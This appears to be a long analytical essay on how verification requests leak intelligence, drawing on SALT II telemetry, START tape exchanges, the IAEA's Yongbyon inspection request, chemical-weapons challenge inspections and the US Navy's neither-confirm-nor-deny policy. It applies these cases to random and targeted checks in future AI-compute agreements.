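Three published State Department records of the SALT II negotiations show how American officials handled missile telemetry. One of them, the *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*, covers a White House discussion in mid-1977. The participants decided to seek a ban on every form of telemetry denial, including encryption and onboard recording. CIA director Stansfield Turner reserved judgment on whether to propose the ban to the Soviets at that time.

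The summary doesn't give Turner's reason. He may have feared that the proposal would show how much his agency relied on telemetry, or he may equally have thought that the timing was bad for the negotiations. *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*, a press report from the final months of the talks, says that the CIA considered telemetry vital to checking a new treaty.

By December 1978 the Soviets had accepted the principle of a ban on denying telemetry when doing so impedes verification, but they had not accepted that the ban would have any practical effect. *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* (Vance, 1978) reports that Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, had not yet acknowledged in talks with Vance that denying telemetry could impede verification, nor had he withdrawn the Soviet claim that telemetry was irrelevant to verification. If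 that claim were true, the Soviets could encrypt all their telemetry and still comply with the ban.

According to *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (Vance, 1978), Vance gave Gromyko an example the next day, saying that "the 29 July practice" would impede verification even under the Soviet wording, and Gromyko did not contradict him. The message does not describe the practice, but Vance was evidently referring to encryption on a test that July.

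Giving a date was a clever way around the problem. The Soviets knew exactly what they had encrypted on 29 July, so they could treat that test as an example of what not to do. They would learn that the Americans had lost something important, but not which channel contained it. The example was less helpful for judging a test that encrypted half as much. Gromyko's silence was also a weak form of agreement, because he could later have said that he had chosen not to argue.

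None of the three documents says that American officials avoided naming channels in order to protect their intelligence. Using a date is consistent with that explanation, but Vance might have preferred a date because it was simple. A dispute in the 1980s provides better evidence, though it is secondhand.

### The SS-24 and SS-25 disputes

SALT II allowed each country to test and deploy one new type of ICBM. The Soviet Union named the ten-warhead SS-24 as its new type. It described another missile, the single-warhead SS-25, as a modernized version of the SS-13 from the 1960s. A difference of more than 5 percent in throw-weight between the SS-25 and the SS-13 was one of the things that would make the SS-25 a second new type, which the treaty prohibited.

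To test the Soviet claim, the Americans needed to know the throw-weight of both missiles. The SS-25's telemetry was encrypted, and most of the SS-13's test flights had taken place long before. Humphrey had raised a similar objection in 1980 about the volume of Soviet missiles. According to reports he cites, American estimates were uncertain by about 10 percent, which made it difficult to verify a change of 5 percent.

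The earlier calculation shows how quickly such errors grow. If the fuel-flow reading is wrong by 10 percent in either direction, the final mass could be from 3,600 to 4,400 kilograms. Subtracting the 1,000-kilogram empty stage leaves a throw-weight of 2,600 to 3,400 kilograms, while the treaty's 5 percent margin would be only 150 kilograms. Readable telemetry therefore might not have settled the dispute, but encryption removed the best chance of settling it.

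Gertz describes a secret 1984 American report containing complaints about encryption on tests of the SS-24, the SS-25 and a submarine missile, the SS-N-20. When the Americans asked why the Soviets had concealed data on an SS-25 test, the Soviet commissioner denied that they had. He added that neither side had strict obligations under SALT II, because the United States had never ratified it. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Carter had asked the Senate to delay its vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but each side still had to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose until it made clear that it would not join.

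The Soviet official then asked the Americans what information they could not pick up. They refused to say, because the answer would have revealed the limits of their electronic collection systems and made those systems less effective.

This is the clearest known example of the monitor's difficulty, although it rests on one newspaper's account of a report that one side wrote. Gertz presents the question as an attempt to obtain intelligence, and it probably was. But a Soviet government that wanted to comply would have needed to ask the same question. SALT II required the Soviets not to impede American verification, and they could not know what would impede it without knowing how the Americans verified, which the Americans had good reason to keep secret.

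The 1984 report may also have damaged the secrecy it was defending. It said that the United States had no "alternative, normally available sources of data" for these tests and had to assume the Soviets knew this. Once the press published that sentence, the Soviets no longer had to rely on their own estimate of whether the United States had other sources.

Soviet spies had already compromised the Rhyolite satellites, which intercepted telemetry. Humphrey suggests that this may have prompted the encryption, but he offers no direct evidence and says only that the loss "may" have come before 1974. A government that has an adversary's satellite manual learns much more from it than from a diplomatic complaint, so the refusal in the SS-25 case makes sense only if the Americans believed that some of their abilities remained secret.

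The Reagan administration charged that Soviet telemetry encryption and the SS-25 missile both violated SALT II. In 1986 it cited Soviet violations as a reason to stop observing the treaty's limits.

### Exchanging recordings under START I

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991, replaced the SALT II rule with a much simpler one. With limited exceptions, the tester had to broadcast all telemetry from its missile tests and could not encrypt it, jam it or keep it in a capsule. Bernard says the two sides would also exchange magnetic tapes containing all the data broadcast during the designated tests. The tester also supplied interpretive data, which explained the format of the recording and where to find measurements such as acceleration.

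Under this arrangement the tester had to provide every channel, so the monitor no longer had to identify the ones it needed. The monitor also received the tape regardless of what its antennas had recorded, so it did not have to admit that they had missed part of a flight. The two sides still had to agree on particular measurements for the interpretive data, but negotiators could derive these from the published limits without discussing what American or Soviet antennas could pick up.

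An AI agreement could similarly require every developer to supply the same records after every covered training run. The verifier's request would then not reveal which facts it was unable to learn from power use or satellite images. Like the missile testers, developers would have to disclose more than they would if the verifier chose which records to request. With START's tapes, each side could even compare its own interceptions with a clean copy and see what its equipment was missing.

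The United States had strong reasons to want this exchange. Lowenthal gives the total throw-weight of Soviet ICBMs in 1982 as about 9.95 million pounds, almost four and a half times the American total of 2.22 million. President Reagan wanted to equalize throw-weight in the second phase of his START proposal, so the Americans needed reliable data about missiles already in service as well as new ones. Lowenthal warned that they would have to start collecting it well before the limit took effect. START I eventually required the Soviet Union to cut its total missile throw-weight by nearly half.

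The Soviet attitude to verification had also changed. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted large arms reductions and had accepted inspections on Soviet territory in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. After that, sharing telemetry was a smaller step than it would have been in 1978. The Soviets received American tapes in return.

### A smaller exchange under New START

START I expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 and required much less telemetry.

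| Treaty | Encryption | Recordings | Limits that telemetry helped to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II | Allowed unless it impeded verification | None | Launch weight and throw-weight |
| START I | Banned, with limited exceptions | Tapes from missile tests | Throw-weight and warheads per missile type |
| New START | No general ban | Equal numbers from each side, for at most five launches a year | None |

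New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It had no limit on throw-weight, and inspectors could look at a missile to check its declared number of warheads. During the negotiations, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that telemetry might not be necessary to verify such a treaty, although American intelligence agencies would probably want to keep exchanging it.

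Russia had become less willing to share telemetry. It was testing new missiles, while the United States was mostly testing models that had been in service for years, so exchanging equal numbers of recordings would not have given the two sides equal information. Russian officials also worried that the data would help the Americans design missile defenses. In December 2009 Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, said that if the United States wanted information about Russian offensive weapons, it should provide information about its missile defenses.

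The compromise let the testing country choose which launches to share. A country that made twelve launches in a year could withhold at least seven recordings, including all those from its newest missile. This protected sensitive programs but made the exchange a poor guide to what was changing. The choice could also reveal something, because a rival might notice that one type of missile never appeared among the recordings. Both governments could accept missing recordings more easily than under START I, because they could check every limit without them. They kept the exchange mainly as a gesture of openness, with some benefit to their intelligence services.

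In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits and continue to give notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, but it stopped the treaty's inspections and data exchanges. In response, the United States announced in June that it would withhold telemetry. When New START expired in February 2026, the duty to exchange recordings ended, as did the treaty's ban on interfering with the other side's satellites and other technical means of verification.

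The loss of telemetry made little difference to checking New START's limits, because those checks had depended on inspections and declarations. It matters more for understanding how new missiles perform. Both countries can still try to intercept each other's test broadcasts, but they again have to work out for themselves what the channels mean, and the testing country can encrypt its broadcasts to keep the other from reading them.

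## What an inspector's choice of site reveals

An inspector who wants to enter a building has to say which one, whereas American officials could complain about Soviet encryption without naming the channels they needed. In 1993 the IAEA asked North Korea to open two undeclared sites at its Yongbyon nuclear center. The request gave the North Koreans a good idea of what American satellites had seen there.

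### Plutonium and waste that did not match

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but the agreement that let the IAEA check its nuclear material took effect only in April 1992. It declared that material the following month. According to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it said it had extracted from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

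Extracting plutonium leaves radioactive waste, and the isotopes in the two should match if they come from the same operation. In the inspectors' samples from North Korea, they did not. In a briefing to the UN Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), its director general Hans Blix compared the plutonium and waste to two gloves from different pairs. The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown. The inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

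The waste was easier to look for than the plutonium. Blix said that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but that extracting each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste. According to Brookings' *A Cornered Dog Will Sometimes Bite* (2004), 30 kilograms of plutonium is enough for about five warheads, or about 6 kilograms each. Extracting 6 kilograms would leave about 1,200 cubic meters of waste, roughly half an Olympic swimming pool.

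North Korea had let the inspectors take these samples freely. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations published by the American national laboratory PNNL, participants recall that the North Koreans did not know how much the samples could reveal. The IAEA had only recently gained access to the technique, through its work in Iraq. Inspectors gave nothing away by asking for a sample while the host underestimated the analysis, but this advantage ended with the first results.

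### The request for two sites

The samples could not show where the missing waste was. For that, the IAEA used satellite images from the United States.

In September 1992 North Korea let IAEA officials visit two places at Yongbyon where the agency suspected waste was held. One was unrelated to nuclear work. The other was a building next to the plutonium plant, which 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) identifies as Building 500. The North Koreans said it had one story, and the visitors saw only military equipment. But satellite images taken during its construction showed a lower story, by then hidden by landscaping. Its layout strongly suggested a waste store. Images from that autumn also showed a second location, the Old Waste Site, being covered with earth. The North Koreans had erased the road to it and planted trees and shrubs.

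Blix first tried to arrange an informal visit to both locations, which he thought North Korea would find less dramatic than a formal demand. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes a cable he sent that December to reassure the North Koreans that his inspectors were not seeking military secrets. He wrote that the agency wanted only to establish what the spaces under the building's floor were for and how they were used.

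On 9 February 1993, after two more months of talks, he formally requested a special inspection. This procedure gives the IAEA access beyond its usual visits when a state's information is inadequate, and the agency had never used it for an undeclared site. Later that month, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors viewed the satellite images in closed session and endorsed the request without a vote.

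### What North Korea could infer

Blix's reassurance about the floor was revealing because no IAEA official had seen the lower story and the North Koreans had denied that it existed. They could infer that someone had photographed the building before the landscaping went in, or that an insider had talked. If they concluded that the source was a photograph, they also learned that analysts were going back through old images to interpret new suspicions. A state that wanted to hide its next building would need to cover the construction site from the start.

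The request to inspect the Old Waste Site similarly showed that the trees had not hidden it. The request did not reveal how sharp the images were or how often a satellite passed over, although the Board members who saw the images could judge their quality.

The United States had photographed Yongbyon by satellite since the 1960s, and the effort North Korea put into landscaping suggests that it expected this. So it probably learned more about how well the Americans interpreted their pictures than about whether they were taking any.

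North Korea may also have learned from the mistakes and omissions. The September visit to a harmless site showed that the IAEA's information could be wrong. If North Korea had other hidden facilities, their absence from the request might have reassured it that they were undetected, though the United States could have chosen not to mention them.

### North Korea's refusal

North Korea objected that both sites were military and that the IAEA had used information from a third party. The agency replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it knew about the sites. This was a fair answer, and it gave the IAEA a reason to look that did not depend on American intelligence. But the samples explained only why inspectors wanted to find more waste, not why they were interested in one particular floor.

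On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It called the American intelligence fabricated and said that accepting the inspection would "legitimize the espionage acts by the United States". It predicted that the Americans would demand access to one military site today and another tomorrow. The IAEA's offer to discuss ways to protect military secrets did not change North Korea's mind.

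On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach of its obligations and referred the matter to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 the IAEA proposed a way of unloading the reactor's fuel that would have let inspectors reconstruct the fuel's history. Fischer says North Korea instead unloaded it so hastily that reconstruction became virtually impossible. North Korea may have been adapting to the embarrassment of 1992, which had shown it what the agency could learn from nuclear material, but it already had an obvious reason to hide the fuel's history.

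The Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed in October 1994, froze the plutonium program but postponed access to the two sites for at least five years. It collapsed before inspectors got in. In return for exposing some of what its satellites could do, the United States got a formal finding that North Korea was breaking the rules, but it never got the waste samples.

### The disclosure dilemma

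The American position in 1992 is an example of a wider problem. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that states often want to reveal intelligence about other states' violations but hold back for fear of exposing their sources and methods. Evidence of cheating helps persuade other governments to act. But the cheat can also use it to work out how the accuser obtained it and block that source or method, which makes the next violation harder to detect.

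President Kennedy accepted this drawback in 1962, when he released photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. According to Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations*, the release did considerable damage to intelligence sources and methods. The article also notes that allies may not believe accusations made without details.

Carnegie and Carson's solution is an international organization that can keep secrets. A state gives the organization its intelligence in confidence, and the organization checks that intelligence against its own findings and acts on it without publishing it. Other governments then get an assessment from a body with less stake in the dispute than the accusing state. The IAEA did roughly this when it combined American images with its own samples and showed the result to a closed meeting. Fischer considers the episode a useful precedent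 for the agency's access to national intelligence.

The two political scientists tested the argument by compiling data on intelligence disclosures and analyzing all known cases of nuclear proliferation. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a political science website, they found that states shared more intelligence once the IAEA became better at protecting it, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell.

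The theory most directly predicts the increase in sharing. The fall in undeclared facilities is harder to attribute to confidentiality, because in the 1990s the IAEA also adopted environmental sampling and reformed its inspections after missing Iraq's secret weapons program. The Cold War had also ended. Few states have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, so there are few cases with which to separate these causes.

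Confidential channels also have drawbacks. The PoliSciData summary mentions that states that supply intelligence gain subtle leverage, and that secrecy conflicts with international organizations' commitment to openness. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, writes that sharing intelligence creates risks for both the agencies and the inspectors. North Korea, for example, accused IAEA officials of joining an American plot. Acton still considers sharing critical to effective verification. Only an international body has the legitimacy to inspect on the ground, but national agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret activity.

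A confidential channel also protects the source less well from the accused state than from everyone else. The IAEA could keep the satellite pictures out of the newspapers, but it had to tell North Korea which site it wanted to visit. The site's location and the remark about the floor were enough for North Korea to work out much of what the pictures showed.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

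The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members a stronger right than the IAEA had at Yongbyon. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that blocking one takes a three-quarters vote of the Executive Council, the body that oversees compliance from day to day. Yet no member has ever requested one, even though the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention in its first five years.

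The disclosure dilemma is one explanation, since a state that requests an inspection has to name a site and give grounds for its concern. Another is that the request is a public accusation. The PNNL participants say this is why nobody used the IAEA's special inspections, since any state subject to one would look guilty. Trapp describes a similar caution at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention. It treated many administrative failures as "implementation deficiencies" to avoid the political animosity that calling them non-compliance would cause.

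An accuser may also fear that inspectors will find nothing. The accused state could have moved the evidence, and would then have an official report to cite in its defense. Other governments may worry that the accused state will demand an inspection of their own sites in return. Or they may prefer to settle concerns through private consultations, which the convention also allows.

Syria is a difficult case for the intelligence explanation. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) begins with the April 2018 attack on Douma, which killed about 43 people. Journalists reported the attack widely, so a government could have requested an inspection without exposing a secret source. None did, and investigators used specially created missions instead. Political consequences or the availability of those missions must have mattered more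 than protecting sources. The intelligence explanation fits the American accusations against Iran better, but the fear that an inspection would find nothing fits them equally well.

The convention's routine inspections avoid most of these problems. They cover facilities that members have declared, and the OPCW picks many of the industrial plants partly at random. Trapp compares the approach to statistical spot checks. A routine visit does not imply that anyone suspects the plant.

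### Random checks of AI clusters

Designers of AI monitoring systems have adopted the same idea. In the systems described earlier, the developer commits to records of its data center's traffic, and the verifier later picks a sample for checking in a secure facility that releases only an agreed form of result. In *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, the verifier also challenges randomly selected outputs, and the developer must show that a permitted computation could have produced them.

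The secure facility protects the contents of the records, but the developer still sees which records the verifier picked. If the records are drawn at random, the choice doesn't depend on anything the verifier knows or suspects, so the developer learns nothing from it. But if the verifier makes a targeted challenge, such as requesting the traffic of one group of servers on one weekend in June, the developer learns that something about that weekend attracted attention. It may then search for a spy or a leak, or move similar work elsewhere.

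The developer also has to believe that the draw was random. Otherwise it might conclude from an unlucky pick that it has a spy, and start a pointless investigation. The two sides could draw the numbers together with a coin-flip protocol, a procedure in which neither can control the result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses such protocols for another part of its system.

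A joint draw stops the verifier from following up a tip. If the verifier instead draws the sample privately, it can slip in a targeted challenge, but this hides its suspicion less well than one might expect. Suppose a month's records come in 1,000 blocks and the verifier opens 20 at random. One block contains a project that the developer especially wants to keep quiet. The developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the verifier suspects this block, in which case it will certainly ask for it. Otherwise the block has a 2 percent chance of coming up. If the verifier asks for it, the developer should put the chance that it was under suspicion at

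0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 85 percent.

If the verifier opened 500 blocks at random, the same calculation would give only 18 percent. The developer knows which records are sensitive, so random challenges provide good cover only when there are many of them.

### What random selection costs

If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random challenges include at least one false record is

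1 − (1 − p)^k.

In the *Fingerprinting* paper's example, 3,200 challenges detect 0.1 percent misreporting with 96 percent probability. This probability hardly depends on how many records the data center produces, so a similar number of challenges can be enough even for a very large one. Inspectors need many more challenges when the violation is a tiny part of the total.

| Share of false records | Chance that 3,200 random challenges find one | Challenges needed for a 95 percent chance |
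|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | Almost certain | About 300 |
| 0.1 percent | 96 percent | About 3,000 |
| 0.01 percent | 27 percent | About 30,000 |
| 0.001 percent | 3 percent | About 300,000 |

Suppose a data center produces 10 million records a month and 1,000 of them, or 0.01 percent, are false. The verifier would need about 30,000 random challenges for a 95 percent chance of finding a false record. Now suppose an informant says that the false records are among 5,000 from a particular weekend. One in five of those is false, so 14 challenges aimed at that weekend would have a slightly better chance of finding one than the 30,000 random challenges. If the informant is right only half the time, the 14 challenges still find a false record 48 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for 3,200 random ones.

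The verifier can make up some of the difference by waiting. If the developer cheats on the same scale every month, 3,200 random challenges a month have a 98 percent chance of catching it within a year. Cankaya argues that this favors the verifier, because a state that wants to stay in an agreement while breaking it has to escape detection every time. Cheating is deterred if the chance of detection, multiplied by what the state would lose if caught, exceeds the expected gain. A state that needs only one short secret run might still accept a 27 percent risk of detection.

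Targeted challenges are also less risky for the verifier here than they were at Yongbyon. North Korea could bury a waste site while the IAEA was negotiating, but a developer that has already committed to its records can't alter them after a challenge arrives. It can still refuse to open them and learn what to avoid next time. A verifier could therefore use random challenges for routine checks and a targeted one when catching a particular violation is worth revealing what it suspects.

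A secret data center would not be on the list from which inspectors select sites at random. Suppose a country has 1,000 buildings with enough electricity for a large cluster, and one of them contains a secret cluster. Inspectors who visited 20 at random would have a 2 percent chance of finding it. A verifier with a satellite image of the right building would be much more likely to find the cluster by naming that building, but the other state could then start working out how the verifier knew.

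## Ships that may or may not carry nuclear weapons

The IAEA revealed information at Yongbyon by asking a question, and a government can also reveal information by answering one, even when the truthful answer is "no". For decades the US Navy has refused to say whether any particular ship carries nuclear weapons, even when the ship carries none. In 1985 this refusal led to a break with New Zealand, an ally since 1951.

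The policy, known as "neither confirm nor deny", dates from the late 1950s. Nukestrat's *The Neither Confirm Nor Deny Policy* (2006) quotes a Navy instruction that forbids personnel to reveal the "presence or absence" of nuclear weapons on any specific ship. Officially, the policy strengthens deterrence and protects ships against sabotage. But Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists and runs Nukestrat, argues that the aim was always to keep foreign ports open to American warships, whatever the host country's rules on nuclear weapons (*In Warming US-NZ Relations, Outdated Nuclear Policy Remains Unnecessary Irritant*).

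### New Zealand and the USS Buchanan

New Zealand's Labour Party won the July 1984 election on a promise to keep out nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships. The US Navy openly said which of its ships had nuclear propulsion, but not which carried nuclear weapons. Late that year, the United States asked New Zealand to admit the USS Buchanan, an older destroyer with conventional engines. According to The Virginian-Pilot, the ship's anti-submarine launcher could fire either conventional or nuclear weapons, so nobody could tell from the launcher which kind was on board.

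American diplomats saw the Buchanan as a compromise. In the oral histories collected by ADST, an American diplomatic history association, Jon Glassman of the State Department recalls a plan to restore access gradually, starting with ships that clearly had no nuclear weapons. Kristensen describes the choice as a test. He says New Zealand had asked for a ship that could not carry nuclear weapons, and the United States had refused. Both accounts may be right, since the Buchanan was probably unarmed but could have been armed, and New Zealand would have had to accept it without confirmation either way.

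New Zealand turned the ship away on 4 February 1985. The White House's *United States Policy Toward the New Zealand Government* (1985), a secret memorandum written later that month, calls the decision a "direct challenge" to a global policy. It announces cuts in military cooperation but warns against economic sanctions. The United States also stopped most intelligence sharing, and in 1986 it suspended its promise to defend New Zealand.

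### Why the Navy would not say "none aboard"

James Morton, then a political officer at the American embassy in Wellington, told ADST that the Navy didn't want the Soviet Union to know when a given ship had no nuclear weapons on board. Loading them takes a while, so the Soviets could have relied on the information for some time after the visit.

American officials also worried about precedent. *Department of Defense Responds to Proposal to Homeport U.S. Aircraft Carrier* (Gabe, 1999) reproduces a 1972 letter in which Defense Secretary Melvin Laird rejected basing a carrier in Japan without nuclear weapons. Laird feared that other countries would make the same demand, which might eventually threaten much of the American nuclear force at sea. He added that the gesture would be useless because, under existing policy, the Navy couldn't tell anyone that the carrier had no nuclear weapons.

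New Zealand's prime minister, David Lange, later suggested that the Americans could stay silent and his government would use its own intelligence to judge whether each ship carried nuclear weapons. But if New Zealand let in only ships without them, letting a ship in would reveal what the Navy was hiding.

Geoffrey Palmer, Lange's deputy, took the proposal to Washington. According to his memoir, quoted in *Neither confirm nor deny* (2015) on the blog Slightly Intrepid, Secretary of State George Shultz replied that New Zealanders were too direct to live with the ambiguity that some Asian countries accepted. Palmer found this persuasive, because the rest of the world would also know that New Zealand meant what it said.

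New Zealand's honesty was therefore part of the difficulty. Suppose that a rival sees a 30 percent chance that a visiting ship is armed. If the host admits every unarmed ship and mistakenly admits only 5 percent of armed ones, an admission reduces the chance to

0.3 × 0.05 / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7) = 2 percent.

If the host admits every ship without looking into it, the chance stays at 30 percent.

### Ten ships, three of them armed

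Clearing one ship can also reveal something about the others, a problem that neither Morton nor Laird mentions. Suppose a fleet has ten similar ships and a rival knows that exactly three carry nuclear weapons. Each time the navy truthfully clears a ship, the rival knows that the three are among fewer remaining ships.

| Ships cleared | Ships left | Chance that each remaining ship is armed | Possible combinations of three armed ships |
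|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 percent | 120 |
| 1 | 9 | 33 percent | 84 |
| 2 | 8 | 38 percent | 56 |
| 3 | 7 | 43 percent | 35 |
| 4 | 6 | 50 percent | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 60 percent | 10 |
| 6 | 4 | 75 percent | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 100 percent | 1 |

After seven clearances, the rival has identified all three armed ships, although the navy has said nothing about them. The first clearance gives the rival only half a bit of information about which ships are armed, while the seventh gives 2 bits. A port official who asks about one ship may think the request is trivial, and for the first ship that is nearly true.

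This works only if the rival has some idea of how many ships are armed. If it knew only that the number was between three and five, it could still infer from five clearances that each remaining ship had at least a 60 percent chance of being armed. If it had no idea of the number and believed that whether one ship was armed was independent of whether the others were, it would learn nothing about the rest from a clearance. Clearances also go out of date once ships return to port and load new weapons.

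The navy would reveal which ships are armed faster if it said a ship was unarmed whenever that was true and refused to comment otherwise. The first refusal would then identify an armed ship. The navy therefore has to refuse to comment on all ten ships to conceal which three are armed.

### How silence unravels

This kind of silence is hard to keep up when each party decides for itself whether to speak. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) study sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it. The sellers may stay silent but cannot lie. Both papers show that, under certain conditions, buyers learn the quality of everything on sale.

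Suppose five people are selling used cars worth $2,000, $4,000, $6,000, $8,000 and $10,000. Buyers know these values but not which car is which, so they offer the average, $6,000, for any car without proof of its value. A mechanic will certify a car's value for free.

The owner of the $10,000 car gets a certificate, since it raises the price by $4,000. The other four cars are worth $5,000 on average, so buyers now offer that for an uncertified car. The $8,000 car is worth more than either the old price or the new one, so its owner gets a certificate too, which lowers the average of the rest to $4,000. The owner of the $6,000 car, who at first had nothing to gain from a certificate, now needs one as well. The average falls to $3,000, the owner of the $4,000 car gets a certificate, and buyers know that the last uncertified car is worth $2,000.

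Economists call this process unraveling. It doesn't have to happen in rounds, because buyers who understand the incentives can assume the worst about a silent seller from the start. It can also stop early or never begin.

One reason some sellers stay silent is the cost of disclosure. If a certificate costs $2,500, the owners of the two best cars still buy one. The owner of the $6,000 car would keep only $3,500 after buying one, less than the $4,000 that buyers offer for an uncertified car, so three sellers stay silent. Verrecchia (1983) analyzed this case in *Discretionary Disclosure*. A company may lose more from what its competitors learn than from a fee.

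Buyers may also doubt that a silent seller has any proof to offer, as Dye (1985) showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. Suppose there are ten cars, two each worth $2,000, $4,000, $6,000, $8,000 and $10,000, and only one owner in each pair has papers proving the car's value. Owners with papers for the $6,000, $8,000 and $10,000 cars show them. The seven silent sellers are the five without papers and the two hiding papers for the $2,000 and $4,000 cars. Their cars are worth about $5,140 on average, so the owner who can prove that a car is worth $4,000 gets more by hiding the papers.

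Finally, a binding rule can forbid everyone from showing proof. The price then stays at $6,000, and buyers learn nothing from an owner's silence. But the owner of the best car loses $4,000 by obeying, so somebody has to enforce the rule.

The US Navy could enforce its rule much more easily than a group of car sellers could, because it owned all the ships and commanded their crews. It also had two audiences with different interests. Saying that a ship carried no nuclear weapons would have pleased New Zealand's government but revealed a weakness to the Soviet Union. Most of the pressure to make exceptions came from host governments.

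That pressure showed in April 1985, two months after the Buchanan dispute, when Chinese leaders told reporters that a visiting American destroyer would carry no nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Bars A-Arms in Its Ports, China Says* reports that the Pentagon, after hours of meetings with the State Department, said only that its policy was unchanged. The State Department then denied giving China any assurance. Admitting an exception for China would have made it very hard to defend refusing one to New Zealand.

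### How well the rule worked

The rule hid which ships were armed, at least officially, but it hid much less about the fleet as a whole. *Nine of ten visiting ships nuclear-capable*, in the archive Papers Past, describes a New Zealand report that counted 150 visits by American ships since 1960 and judged 96 of those ships able to carry nuclear weapons. Another newspaper account of an official assessment, in the same archive, suggests that a ship's route offered further clues, because a ship making a special trip from Hawaii and back had less need of nuclear weapons than one on its way to another theater. Soviet analysts could make similar guesses, and it isn't clear how much American silence added to their uncertainty.

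The rule also required allies to stay quiet. Nukestrat's *The 1988 National Election* describes the case of Denmark, which had long banned nuclear weapons from its territory in peacetime but never asked whether visiting ships complied. In April 1988 its parliament voted to have the government remind visiting warships of the ban. Captains would not have had to say anything, but the State Department's guidance for reporters said the resolution might require procedures that would "create the assumption" that a visiting ship was unarmed, and that this would compromise American policy.

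The Danish government called an election over the issue and stayed in office. It then settled on a clearance letter that assumed ships would follow Danish rules but did not mention nuclear weapons. The United States accepted this and a month later sent a destroyer capable of carrying nuclear weapons to Aalborg.

Kristensen concludes that punishing New Zealand failed to stop the trouble from spreading, citing the Danish case and Sweden's 1990 decision to enforce its own ban. He is right about the political damage, but the Danish case left the policy intact. Glassman says the sanctions were meant partly as a lesson for Europe and Japan, and the threat of similar treatment strongly influenced the Danish campaign.

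Kristensen's claim about the policy's real purpose is also only partly convincing. Nukestrat's *USS Randolph and the Nuclear Diplomatic Incident* (2006) describes a dispute in 1967, when the American ambassador in Copenhagen wanted to tell the Danish prime minister in confidence that visiting ships would be unarmed. The State Department refused. It would rather cancel that year's visits than let Denmark say publicly that its ban covered warships and that the United States accepted this. If the United States had cared only about access to Danish ports, it would not have offered to give up the visits, though it might have done so to keep access to many other ports.

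### After the weapons came ashore

By the end of the 1980s, the Navy's retirements were revealing, without any announcement, that some ships carried no nuclear weapons. Burns reported in *Big cut in U.S. nuclear fleet, says Greenpeace* (December 1989) that the number of ships able to carry nuclear weapons had fallen from 187 to 49 in two years, according to Navy figures that Greenpeace had obtained. If 40 ships were armed at both dates (an invented number), the chance that any given nuclear-capable ship was armed would have risen from 21 to 82 percent.

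In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use in battle, off surface ships and attack submarines. The Navy completed the withdrawal in 1992. An announcement that every surface ship is unarmed avoids the problem in the ten-ship example, because no armed ships are left for a rival to find by elimination. It still tells the rival that the total is zero, but the United States was now willing to admit that.

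The Navy still kept its rule about individual ships. The 2006 instruction says it is "general U.S. policy" not to deploy nuclear weapons on surface ships, but it forbids sailors to say that their own ship has none. Britain took a similar position. Kristensen calls this pretending, and in peacetime it hides almost nothing. The rule does have one use. If a navy started refusing to answer only when the weapons came back, the refusal would reveal their return.

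New Zealand also kept its law. Stars and Stripes' *US Navy to return to New Zealand after 30-year rift over nukes* (2016) reported plans for the first port call in three decades, and the destroyer USS Sampson arrived that November. New Zealand's foreign minister had said he would not ask what the ship carried. Removing the weapons made this compromise possible, but the two countries took another 24 years to reach it.

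The compromise may not last. The United States plans to put a nuclear cruise missile back to sea, which Larsen and Wirtz (2025), in *Neither Confirm nor Deny*, see as a challenge to the Navy's public statements. Readers would notice if the Navy dropped the sentence about its general policy. A missile carried only by submarines would change little for New Zealand, whose law already excludes American attack submarines because they are nuclear-powered. But Trachtenberg (2026), in *Full Steam Ahead on the SLCM-N*, defends putting the missile on surface ships as well, which would make any destroyer's visit as awkward as the Buchanan's.

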